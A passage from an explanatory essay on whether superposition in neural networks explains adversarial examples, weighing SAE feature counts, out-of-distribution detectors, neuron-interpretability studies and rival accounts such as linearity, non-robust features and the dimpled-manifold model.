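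The FGSM results fit the prediction less well. The extra features fade with depth, and the count is almost normal in the last stage. The average rose by only 2.1, so if the fooled images had as many active features as PGD images and the rest had the normal number, FGSM fooled fewer than one image in 100. FGSM is weaker than PGD, but it fools many ordinary image classifiers. Unless it almost always failed here, it must have caused most of its errors without raising the count as much as PGD did. Gorton and Lewis averaged over all images, so their figures do not show whether the count was higher when an attack succeeded.

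Comparing the two attacks also roughly controls for the size of the disturbance. FGSM activates more extra features than PGD in the first layer but far fewer in the last, so the rise there must depend on the direction of the change as well as its size. This fits the small-nudge form, but every effective attack depends on direction, even in a network without superposition.

A count also doesn't measure how strongly each feature is active. Suppose a clean image activates 126 features at strength 1, and an attack adds 225 at strength 0.1. The L0 is then 351, however the features overlap. If the overlaps have random signs, the typical interference on another feature rises by less than 1 per cent. But if each added feature has an overlap of 0.1 with the same target feature, together they raise the target's readout by 2.25, more than twice the value of a feature active at strength 1.

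### Why a sparse autoencoder may use more features

An SAE trained on clean images may use more entries on attacked ones even if the network has no superposition, possibly because the attack makes the activations larger. An entry becomes active when a weighted sum of the network's activations exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5 and the sum is 0.3 on a clean image, an attack that doubles every activation raises the sum to 0.6 and switches the entry on, although the relative sizes of the activations have not changed. PGD may enlarge activations when it keeps increasing the error after the answer is already wrong. Gorton and Lewis standardised the activations using ordinary training images, which does not keep attacked activations at their usual size. Rescaling the attacked activations to a normal length before counting active entries would remove the effect of scale.

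Alternatively, the attack may move the activations in a direction that is rare on clean images. The SAE has no single entry for that direction, so it approximates the direction with many entries that fit poorly. A large rise in reconstruction error would suggest that this is happening and that the extra entries do not describe real features.

Even if the extra features are real, they need not interfere with each other. A small change to an image could weakly activate a hundred features whose directions are all perpendicular. An accurate SAE would then show a hundred more active features, although none of them would affect another's readout.

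Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that SAEs and several other methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. They recommend testing each finding against explicit alternatives. One such test could train an SAE on a ResNet-18 with random weights, then attack that network until its predictions change. If L0 rose about as much as it does in the trained network, the rise would not require learned features.

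One of the two earlier studies of shifted text found more active SAE features and the other found fewer, so together they don't show how SAEs usually respond to unfamiliar data.

A more direct test would use the signs and strengths of the extra features. For each attacked image, one could add up the extra features' contributions to the readout of the wrong class, then compare the total with that of randomly chosen features at the same strengths. If interference causes the error, the total should be much larger for the attacked image. The test would need accurate feature directions, but it could detect a harmful combination even when the number of active features was normal.

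### Three kinds of natural shift

Data can change in ways that have little to do with attacks. Interference from rare combinations directly explains errors in only one of three cases:

- **Familiar features appear in a new combination.** A classifier may know camels and ice but have never seen a camel on ice. If it represents both as separate directions, their combined interference could cause an error.
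- **The input contains features the network never learned.** An unknown animal may have markings for which the network has no direction. The network can respond only with the features it has, so it may make an error because it lacks the relevant knowledge.
- **Frequencies or correlations change.** The same kinds of input occur in different proportions, or a clue that used to predict the answer no longer does.

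The last case can greatly increase the error rate without changing how the network processes any input. Suppose a classifier errs on 20 per cent of images with a rare pairing of features and 2 per cent of all others. If the pairing appears in 1 per cent of images, the overall error rate is about 2.2 per cent. If it appears in 50 per cent, the overall error rate is 11 per cent. Interference might explain why the classifier errs more often on the pairing, but the overall error rate rises because the pairing has become more common.

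A real distribution shift can combine all three cases, so lower accuracy on new data is weak evidence for interference unless researchers also know which features the network represents and how it responds to them.

### Detecting unfamiliar images from pairs of channels

Software that detects unfamiliar inputs could show whether they contain unusual combinations. Sastry and Oore (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices*, built a detector that examines pairs of channels in an image classifier. A channel is the output of one filter, a map of how strongly that filter responds at each position in the image. If the rows of F are the channels of one layer, the Gram matrix is

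G = F F^T

The entry in row i and column j is the sum of the product of channels i and j over all positions. It is large when both channels are strongly active in the same places. Each diagonal entry pairs a channel with itself, which measures its overall strength. To give strong activations more weight, Sastry and Oore also raised every activation to powers from 2 to 10 before multiplying, then took the corresponding root of the result.

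For each class, they recorded the smallest and largest value of every entry over the training images that the network assigned to that class. For a new image, the detector looks up the ranges for the predicted class and measures how far each entry falls outside its range:

(min − value)/|min| if the value is too low, (value − max)/|max| if it is too high

The method adds up these deviations in each layer, divides each layer's total by that layer's average deviation on ordinary images, and sums the results. An image counts as unfamiliar if its total exceeds the 95th percentile for ordinary test images. To save time, Sastry and Oore usually applied the method to the row sums of G rather than to each entry.

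The detector worked well on images very different from the training data. With networks trained on CIFAR-10, it detected an average of 98.7 per cent of images from other collections, such as house numbers and indoor scenes. A simpler method, based on the probability the classifier gave to its top answer, detected 51.8 per cent. With networks trained on CIFAR-100, the averages were 93.4 and 19.2 per cent.

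These results don't necessarily show that unfamiliar images activate unusual pairs of features. Sastry and Oore also tested the diagonal entries alone, which contain no pairs of different channels. The table gives the percentage of unfamiliar images detected. All the individual results are for ResNets.

| Training images | Unfamiliar images | Single channels | Pairs | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
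| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 97.8 | 97.6 | 97.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 98.6 | 98.8 | 98.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 83.1 | 79.1 | 81.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | Scenes (LSUN) | 95.6 | 97.2 | 97.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 33.3 | 32.9 | 32.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 12.9 | 11.4 | 12.1 |
| Average of 24 comparisons, without CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | | 95.4 | 95.6 | 95.7 |

In the best version of Sastry and Oore's detector, which measures deviations from the range, single channels detected unfamiliar images almost exactly as well as pairs. Pairs do contain some useful information, since they raised the mean detection rate from 86.6 to 90.1 per cent when the detector measured deviations from the average instead.

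A pair of channels can look abnormal just because one of them is unusually strong. If one channel is three times as strong as usual, its product with every other channel also triples. Dividing each off-diagonal entry by √(G_ii G_jj) would largely remove this effect and show whether two channels are active together more than their separate strengths would suggest. Row sums make unusual combinations even harder to identify, because they add up a channel's products with all the others.

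The detector performed poorly when the new images resembled the training images. With a network trained on CIFAR-10, it detected only about a third of the CIFAR-100 images, and pairs of channels worked no better than single channels. Both datasets contain small photographs of animals and vehicles, so new combinations of familiar features would plausibly matter most here. Sastry and Oore also found that the earlier layers were the most useful for detection. Much of the detector's success may therefore come from differences in texture or image quality rather than from unusual combinations of whole objects or parts.

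Channels are not necessarily features, and the method does not measure overlaps between directions. It also detects images that belong to none of the known classes, so any answer the classifier gives for them is wrong. Detection shows that the activations are unusual, but not that the unusual parts caused the classifier's answer.

### Missing familiar features

Dietterich and Guyer (2022) suggest in *The Familiarity Hypothesis* that many detectors recognise new kinds of object by the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of unfamiliar ones. If an image contains nothing the network has learned to recognise, few of the network's features respond strongly, and no class gets a high score.

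*Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* (2023) describes how researchers test such detectors. They train a classifier on familiar classes, then usually show it equal numbers of images from familiar and new classes. They rank the images by a familiarity score, often the maximum softmax probability, which is the probability the classifier gives to its top answer.

On this hypothesis, new objects would produce too little familiar activity, whereas PGD images activate too many features, so the two kinds of failure may look different inside a network. A detector based on familiarity would miss a new animal standing next to a familiar dog, because the dog activates familiar features. This error could occur without any interference between the two animals' features.

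The simplest explanation for a missing feature is that the object lacks the property that the feature represents. Interference is also possible, because negative overlap can hide a feature that is present, as in the opposed pairs. A familiar feature may also be weak because related features that normally support it are absent, as with the "Christmas" readout. To show interference, an experimenter would need to find that the network's readout of the property is too low on images known to contain it.

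Sastry and Oore's detector could help test the familiarity hypothesis if it reported values below the normal range separately from those above it. It combines the two into one total, so a high total does not show whether features were missing or unusually strong. The total also treats the two unequally, because if an entry cannot be negative, a value below the minimum can add at most 1, while a value above the maximum can add any amount.

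A classifier can also confidently mistake a new class for a similar known one, which *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls the "familiarity trap". The features that lead to the wrong answer may really be present in the input. A wolf has many dog-like features, so a network trained on dogs but not wolves can classify it as "dog" without a false readout of any feature.

Class scores can hide unfamiliar features. *COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to small weights in the final layer, which suppress features that do not help distinguish the known classes. Suppose the score for "dog" is 1 × fur + 0.05 × scales. An image with a fur value of 0.9 and no scales gets 0.9, and an image with the same fur value and a scales value of 1 gets 0.95. The scores are similar, although fur and scales are an unusual combination.

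Rabinowitz and colleagues therefore used the features both before and after multiplying them by the weights. Their detector checks whether familiar features are missing and whether unfamiliar ones are present. Both sets of values improved its performance, so missing familiar features are not the only useful sign of novelty. This does not show that the unfamiliar features interfere with the familiar ones, since the scales in the example barely affect the score.

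### New combinations of familiar properties

The controlled experiments by Uselis and colleagues are closer to the case the interference account explains. Their test images showed single objects that combined familiar attribute values in new pairs, so an unfamiliar colour or shape could not explain the errors.

Their result on additive structure shows how a network can handle a pairing it has never seen. Suppose it represents every object as the sum of one vector for colour and one for shape. Its activation vector for a blue square is then

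h(blue, square) = h(blue, circle) + h(red, square) − h(red, circle)

The three familiar objects determine the vector for the new one. With little variety in training, a network may instead learn one response to red circles and another to blue circles, without separating colour from shape, and so it can fail on a blue square. The interference account applies only if the network has learned both features and their directions disrupt each other or a third feature's readout. Counting the blue-square failure as a failure on "familiar features newly combined" would be misleading, because colour and shape are familiar to a person but the network has no separate features for them.

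Later layers can also respond to sums in unexpected ways. Steering vectors change a language model's behaviour when added to its activations. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) found two steering vectors that each worked for one task but whose sum steered the model towards an unrelated third task. This resembles the 3 and 0 that a small network classified as a 5.

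However, overlap may not explain Hewitt's result. A single vector also steered the model towards four different tasks, only one at each of four strengths. In the readout equation, doubling a vector doubles its effect on every readout. That could bring new features above a threshold, but it would not by itself switch off the earlier ones, so the later layers must process the vector in a more complicated way. Hewitt also used gradient descent to find the vectors, so the experiment shows that such combinations exist, but not that ordinary inputs contain them.

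### A waterbird on land

A network can fail on a rare pair even when it represents both features perfectly. Suppose a network is trained to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds, with equal numbers of each. In the training photographs, 95 per cent of waterbirds are on water and 95 per cent of landbirds are on land. The network always recognises the background, but it correctly identifies the type of bird from its shape only 90 per cent of the time. The two sources of information are otherwise independent.

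When a bird looks like a waterbird but stands on land, the best estimate from the training data is

P(waterbird) = (0.90 × 0.05) / (0.90 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95) ≈ 0.32

The classifier should therefore answer "landbird". It should follow the background whenever the two clues disagree, which makes it right on 95 per cent of the training images but wrong on every waterbird on land. The background is a shortcut, a clue that usually predicts the answer in training but does not determine it. The network would make the same error even if bird shape and background had perpendicular directions, so adding dimensions would not help.

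Interference would cause the error differently. The feature for land would distort the readout of the bird's shape, or the two together would falsely activate another feature. To distinguish these causes, one could place the same picture of a waterbird on water, land and a plain grey background, then measure the readout for "waterbird" before the final layer combines it with the background:

- If the readout is the same on all three backgrounds and only the answer changes, the network is using a shortcut.
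- If it is high on water but equally low on grey and land, the readout depends on support from the water feature.
- If it is lower on land than on grey, the land feature is probably interfering with it.

The measurement has to use a direction that later layers read. A new readout trained on the activations might compensate for the background, even though the network does not use that readout. Retraining only the final layer on a balanced set of images would not separate the explanations, because it could reduce the network's reliance on the background but could also produce a readout with less interference.

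A small network with known features would allow a stronger test. Its training data could include a third property, such as snow, that is equally rare with both kinds of bird. Snow then gives no clue to the type of bird, so the network has no reason to use it as a shortcut, even though snow and waterbirds seldom occur together. The two explanations make different predictions:

| Change | If a shortcut causes the errors | If interference causes the errors |
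|---|---|---|
| Give the network enough dimensions for perpendicular features | Errors remain | Errors disappear |
| Replace land with snow that is equally rare for both birds | Errors disappear | Errors can remain |
| Remove the background's direct effect on the final score | The correct answer returns | The distorted bird readout remains |

The experimenter would have to check that the wider network uses perpendicular directions, because training can leave correlated features overlapping even when there is room to separate them. The two causes can also occur together, as when a network relies on the background and also has a weaker readout for waterbirds that are not on water. The same uncertainty applies to CLIP's lower accuracy on rare pairs.

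### How seldom a neuron serves two unrelated concepts

Several studies in 2026 re-examined individual neurons, the units in a language model's MLP layers. Their results bear on how often unrelated features get mixed together. Many neurons seem to respond to unrelated inputs, a property called polysemanticity. Researchers often attributed this to superposition and used SAEs to find cleaner features. But Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a description of a model's activity in terms of MLP neurons is as sparse as one in terms of SAE features.

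In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, a researcher at the company Goodfire, treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate poles. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 per cent of poles had one main job, about 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent were not yet understood. The figures depend on how broadly one defines a job and how many weak activations one includes.

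Cammarata also argues that researchers misread the evidence from an early image classifier, InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Changing the architecture, while keeping the model size and training data the same, made 99 to 100 per cent of them easy to interpret. Neurons in smaller versions covered broader concepts, such as all cars instead of one type, but did not combine unrelated ones. If this is generally true, a network with too little space should mainly confuse related things. This confusion would resemble the merged features in the toy models more than false signals between unrelated features.

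In an Anthropic study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what activates a language model's neurons and what those neurons add to its output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking tool and the other about the author of a Gospel. In both cases, the neuron promotes the word "John", which is part of each answer. Across the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

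On ordinary inputs, this makes a single neuron unlikely to add an unrelated concept by mistake. But polysemanticity and superposition are different, as *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains. In a layer with two neurons, one feature could activate both equally, and another could activate them with equal strength but opposite signs. Each neuron would respond to both features, even though the features' directions are perpendicular.

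Interference can also occur between neurons that each contribute only one concept. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes each neuron as adding a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream, the shared set of activations that passes from layer to layer. A model has far more neurons than the stream has dimensions, so these vectors cannot all be perpendicular. A later layer that reads one neuron's contribution can therefore also pick up signals from others. Counting how many concepts each neuron contributes does not measure this interference.

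Even a sparse share of a model's neurons can include many neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open language models, keeping only as many of the strongest neurons as were needed to limit the rise in loss to 2.9 per cent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share needed for each token fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. These neurons are spread over many layers, and larger models also have wider residual streams, so the increase does not show that interference gets worse.

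Weak activations matter especially for attacks. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in the experts of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Experts are sub-networks, and the model uses only some of them for each token. The model's loss rose by only 2.9 per cent, so most of the weak activations have little combined effect on ordinary text.

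This need not be true under attack. The experiment kept the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons in a layer's chosen experts, leaving 3,776 weak ones. Suppose each weak neuron changes the readout of some feature by 0.001. With random signs, the total change has a standard deviation of about 0.06. If an attacker could give all the changes the same sign, the total would be about 3.8, several times the value of a fully present feature. An attacker could not set thousands of activations that precisely by choosing words, but one who can adjust every pixel of an image has much finer control. Neurons that seem to have one clear function on ordinary inputs are therefore compatible with the small-nudge form.

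Studies based on ordinary text also provide little evidence about rare combinations of whole features. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a response to the Goodfire studies, gives explaining unexpected behaviour outside the training data as one of the original reasons for studying networks' internal workings. A neuron that rarely contributes two unrelated concepts on sampled text might do so more often on unusual inputs. Even if it did not, the neurons active on such an input could still interfere with one another.

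A useful test could be to attack both of Cammarata's image classifiers, the original InceptionV1 and the more interpretable version, and compare their accuracy. The two have the same size and training data. If mixed neurons were a major cause of vulnerability, the version with clearer neurons should resist attacks better. The architectural changes might affect robustness in other ways, so the test should also measure overlaps between the directions that later layers read. If those overlaps were similar in both versions, equal vulnerability would not be evidence against the interference account, even if one version had much clearer neurons.

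## Other explanations of the same errors

Researchers had several explanations of adversarial examples before anyone proposed superposition as a cause. In the three that are still influential, the cause is many small changes that add up, patterns in the data, or the position of the boundary between classes. Gorton and Lewis list six phenomena that superposition could explain, but these older explanations also account for most of them.

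### Small changes that add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. A linear model scores an image x by w · x, where w contains one weight per pixel. If an attacker may change each pixel by at most ε, the best attack changes every pixel by the full amount, up or down according to the sign of its weight. With n pixels and weights of average size m, the score moves by

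ε m n

With a fixed limit on the change to each pixel, the total effect on the score can still grow with the number of pixels. With 784 pixels, weights of size 0.05 and a per-pixel limit of ε = 0.25, the score moves by 9.8, which can take a classifier from 99 per cent confidence in one digit to 99 per cent confidence in another. Changes of the same size with random signs typically move the score by only 0.35.

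The small-nudge form relies on the same arithmetic but does not require features to overlap. Goodfellow and colleagues tested logistic regression, a linear classifier with no hidden layer, on handwritten 3s and 7s. An attack with ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6 to 99 per cent, although a person could still read the digits. The classifier computes a single score from 784 inputs and so has nothing in superposition, which shows that superposition is not necessary for adversarial vulnerability.

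Having many inputs is not enough to cause adversarial examples either. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives conditions under which a linear classifier has adversarial examples when the correct rule is also linear. A small change must cross the classifier's boundary without crossing the true one. A classifier identical to the correct rule therefore has no adversarial examples, however many pixels it uses. A full explanation must also include why the classifier is sensitive to the wrong directions. For compressed networks, Stevinson and colleagues argue that linearity makes gradient attacks possible, while overlaps between features determine which directions are sensitive.

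Deep networks are also only partly linear. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and is exactly linear within each. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that images and their attacked versions lie in different regions, and that FGSM attacks cross more regions than random changes do. This rules out an exactly linear response, but the response could still be approximately linear if the linear function changes little from one region to the next.

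### Useful patterns that break easily

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, attribute adversarial examples to the data. They define a feature as any function f of the input, not as a direction in a network. For labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is clearly above zero. It is robust if this average stays above zero even when an attacker can change each input slightly. Training for accuracy favors the use of any useful feature, whether or not it is robust.

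A faint texture, for example, might have an average strength of +0.01 in pictures of cats and −0.01 in pictures of dogs. Across a whole image, it could be a reliable clue, but an attacker who can change its strength by 0.02 can reverse it.

Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that mainly contained the patterns that an adversarially trained network uses. Ordinary training on this set produced a classifier with considerable resistance to attacks. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, found much less resistance when they used stronger attacks or other training methods.

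Li and colleagues also built images that contained only non-robust patterns and compared how well networks learned from these and from natural images. On Tiny-ImageNet, networks trained with labels kept 64.5 per cent of their usual accuracy. Diffusion models, which learn without labels by removing noise from images, kept 14.1 per cent. With images containing only robust patterns, the figures were 88.0 and 86.1 per cent. The usefulness of a non-robust pattern therefore depends on the training method as well as the data.

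Superposition could also affect which features are fragile. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature can be robust if its direction is perpendicular to the directions that determine the answer, and brittle if it overlaps with them. The two explanations can also apply together, as in Elimadi's toy networks, where adversarial training removed the features that were weakest in the data and superposition fell as a result.

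### A boundary close to every image

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, observe that natural images fill only a tiny part of the space of possible images. They lie near a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than an image has pixels, so the classifier is trained only on images near this surface. According to Shamir and colleagues, training first moves the boundary between two classes close to the whole surface, then forms shallow dimples in the boundary that put each training image on the correct side. A short step away from the surface is then enough to cross the boundary.

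A newer geometric explanation is that the region a network assigns to each class fills so much of the space of possible images that every image is close to it. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) started from random noise and altered it until a network assigned it to a chosen class with more than 90 per cent confidence. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 colour values. For an ordinary network, the resulting images varied along about 3,060 effective dimensions, compared with about ten for natural images of one class.

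Across 18 networks, those with higher accuracy under attack tended to have fewer effective dimensions, though even the most robust had about 250. The confidence threshold may explain part of this correlation. Robust networks are typically only 60 to 70 per cent confident on images they classify correctly, so a 90 per cent threshold is stricter for them. The measurement also describes only the network's answers, not what causes them. Interference could be one reason a network confidently accepts such a wide range of images.

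### Existence, appearance and transfer

The existence of adversarial examples is the first of Gorton and Lewis's six phenomena. Superposition predicts them in networks with enough overlap between features. The linear explanation predicts them too, and it also applies to classifiers with no hidden layer.

Superposition also predicts that perturbations should look unlike the target class, because an attacker can use features unrelated to it. But it doesn't explain why the noise tends to be high-frequency, and the other explanations predict an unfamiliar appearance equally well. In Goodfellow and colleagues' linear classifier, which distinguished 3s from 7s, the best attack followed the signs of the weights and didn't recognisably resemble either digit. Shamir and colleagues point out that a step perpendicular to the surface of natural images consists of many tiny positive and negative changes,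 which look like noise.

Superposition predicts that attacks made for one network will fool another only if we also assume that the data make features overlap in similar ways in separately trained networks. This was true for some of Stevinson and colleagues' synthetic data but not all. Ilyas and colleagues' explanation only requires that networks trained on similar data learn the same useful patterns. They trained five types of network on images altered to fool a ResNet-50. The types that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by attacks made for the ResNet-50.

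Goodfellow and colleagues provide evidence that adversarial examples can transfer between classifiers without shared hidden features. They altered digits to fool a deep network, then gave them to a linear classifier. When both were wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6 per cent of the time. Overlaps in a hidden layer cannot be the common cause of these errors, because the linear classifier has no hidden layer. When the deep network and a strongly non-linear classifier were both wrong, they agreed only 54.3 per cent of the time.

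### The effects of adversarial training

Gorton and Lewis also use superposition to explain why adversarial training is difficult and lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. Superposition lets a network represent more features, so reducing it lowers the network's capacity. This explanation predicts a loss of accuracy only where adversarial training reduces superposition, and the evidence from larger networks does not consistently show that it does. Ilyas and colleagues predict the loss more directly, because adversarial training makes the network ignore useful clues. Shamir and colleagues attribute the loss to deeper dimples, which make the boundary turn more sharply between training images.

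Much of the extra computation in adversarial training goes into searching for new attacks throughout training, so it needs no special explanation. Adversarial training also doesn't always reduce accuracy. In one of Goodfellow and colleagues' larger digit classifiers, it reduced the error on ordinary images from 1.14 to 0.78 per cent. This result is consistent with superposition if the network had spare capacity, but we can't predict it from superposition without measuring how much capacity the task needs.

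A better prediction is that robust networks are easier to interpret, because a neuron is more likely to respond to a single concept if features overlap less. However, Ilyas and colleagues would also expect this, because robust networks rely less on patterns that people cannot see. For a simple two-class problem that does not involve superposition, they prove that adversarial training can bring a classifier's gradient closer to the line between the class averages.

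A sparse autoencoder (SAE) could help distinguish between these explanations. If superposition makes ordinary networks hard to interpret, an accurate SAE should extract features about as recognisable as those of robust networks. If the networks instead rely on patterns that people cannot see, the extracted features should still be hard to recognise.

### Learning from mislabelled attacks

Ilyas and colleagues' best-known experiment is the hardest of the six phenomena for superposition to explain. They trained an ordinary classifier, then altered each training image slightly so that the classifier assigned it to a different class, and relabelled the image with that class. A picture that clearly showed a dog might now be labelled "cat". They then trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary images with correct labels.

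| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a version of ImageNet with fewer classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked, with a random new class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked, with the new class fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The visible object is almost useless for predicting the label when the new class is random, but if every dog is relabelled "cat", the network is trained to associate the visible object with the wrong class. Even then, accuracy reached 43.7 per cent on CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10 per cent.

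Ilyas and colleagues conclude that the attacks added real but non-robust patterns of the new class, which the second network then recognised in ordinary images. But some of the added patterns may have been robust. In the version with random classes, *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) attributes at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy to faint robust patterns in the attacked images.

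Gorton and Lewis suggest that the attacks contain interfering combinations of useful circuits, but it is not clear why these would help a second network. Suppose an attacker makes the first network classify an image as "cat" by slightly activating its features for brick, grass and a hundred other things that overlap with its cat feature. A second network could learn to label this mixture "cat", but that should be of little use on ordinary pictures of cats, which do not contain the mixture. It would help if the brick and grass features also overlapped with the cat feature in the second network, but that network starts from random weights and is trained without any correctly labelled cats.

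Some of the attack may be genuine evidence. In the earlier example of six classes arranged in a hexagon, a sixth of the attack's squared size changes the evidence for the original and target classes, and the remaining five sixths changes the evidence for the other four.

The second network could also learn to imitate the first network's function without having the same overlaps between features. In a linear network, the best attack from one class to another is proportional to the weights that the network uses to compare the two classes' scores. A second network that learns to respond to these attacks can therefore recover those weights and the first network's ability to classify ordinary images. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) shows that when two networks compute the same function with different internal representations, attacks on the input transfer perfectly, but attacks added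 directly to the activations generally do not.

This could explain the experiment equally well in networks with and without superposition, so the result is not good evidence for superposition. The explanation is only approximate for deep networks, whose gradients change from image to image.

Shamir and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. Suppose ordinary images lie at height 0, and the first network's boundary passes below the cats at −1 and above the dogs at +1, with "cat" above the boundary. The attack moves cats down to −2 and dogs up to +2, and the experimenter swaps their labels. The second network, trained on these images, must place the dog pictures labelled "cat" above its boundary and the cat pictures labelled "dog" below it. If its boundary stays one unit from these images, it passes at +1 near the dogs and −1 near the cats, just as the first network's did. The second network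 therefore classifies ordinary cats and dogs correctly.

### Attacks that teach nothing useful

The experiment fails with a different kind of attack. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) searched for changes that fooled one ResNet-18 but not ten other networks trained on the same data from different starting points. The results below are for CIFAR-10, with each colour value changed by at most 8/255.

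| | Ordinary PGD | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fools the original network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Fools a newly trained network in the same way | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Accuracy of a network trained on the attacked images, with original labels | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| Accuracy of the same network, with shifted labels | 40.4% | 75.9% |

The labels were shifted by one class, so a network that ignored the attack would learn to give every ordinary image the shifted label. The second network mostly did this with Nakkiran's attack. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful patterns. They also took the result as further evidence that attacks transfer when they contain patterns other networks can learn from.

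Interference specific to one network could produce attacks like Nakkiran's. But ordinary PGD attacks often transfer, and a second network often learns something useful from them, so explaining them by superposition also requires overlaps that separate networks share. Nakkiran's result is a problem for the simplest version of Shamir and colleagues' explanation too, because these attacks also moved images across the first network's boundary, yet the second network learned almost nothing about the original classes from them.

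Nakkiran gives another example of vulnerability that does not seem to need superposition. Classifiers are trained to distinguish almost entirely black squares from almost entirely white ones, with 10 per cent of the training labels wrong. A simple classifier can withstand changes of 0.9 to every pixel, but a ResNet-18 trained until it fits nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones, fails after a change of 0.01. The same network is robust if training stops after one pass through the data, so the vulnerability comes from fitting the wrong labels.

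### Width and depth

If narrower layers have more superposition, deep and narrow networks should be easier to attack than shallow and wide ones with the same accuracy and number of parameters. Critics of the superposition hypothesis also point to evidence of the opposite. *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* (2021) reports that reducing the width or depth of an image classifier can improve its robustness under adversarial training, and that reducing the width is slightly more effective. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) also finds that architecture has a large effect on robustness.

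Defenders of the hypothesis reply that it does not predict more superposition in narrower, deeper networks, because two networks that learn the same features and have the same total number of neurons may have similar amounts of superposition. Critics answer that if a layer has to carry a fixed amount of information about an image, a narrow layer must carry more per neuron.

That answer holds only if every layer carries the same information. A narrow layer may represent fewer features, as in Elhage and colleagues' toy models. A deep network can also compute some features in one layer and discard them before the next. A layer also may not use its full width, as Stevinson and colleagues found in their image classifiers without a narrow final layer.

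The architecture results therefore count against a general rule that narrower networks are more vulnerable. They would also count against interference as a cause if the features that affect the narrower networks' answers overlapped more strongly. Adversarial training complicates the comparison because it can change which features each network represents.

### Where the explanations disagree

Several causes can operate in the same network. Stevinson and colleagues note that an attack finds whichever weakness needs the smallest change, so superposition may matter most in networks with little capacity and less elsewhere. The explanations make different predictions in some controlled comparisons:

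| Comparison | Prediction if superposition is the main cause | Prediction of a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Separate a network's feature directions without changing its features or accuracy | Attacks need larger changes | Non-robust patterns: attacks work about as well, because the network still uses the same patterns |
| Train networks on the same data and compare pairs with similar and different overlaps | Attacks transfer better between networks with similar overlaps | Non-robust patterns: attacks transfer whenever both networks use the same patterns |
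| Identify the features that an attack changes | Many are unrelated to the target class but overlap with its direction | Non-robust patterns: most accompany the target class in ordinary images |
| Restrict attacks to changes that produce natural-looking images | Some unusual combinations of whole features still cause predictable false readouts | Dimpled manifold: attacks need much larger changes |

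An experimenter could compare transfer more precisely by using Nakkiran's method on a small classifier with known features to search for attacks that fool one network but not others trained on the same data. If interference causes these errors, those attacks should rely on overlaps that the other networks lack, and attacks that transfer should rely on overlaps that the networks share. If both kinds of attack used the same overlaps, something else would have to determine which ones transfer.
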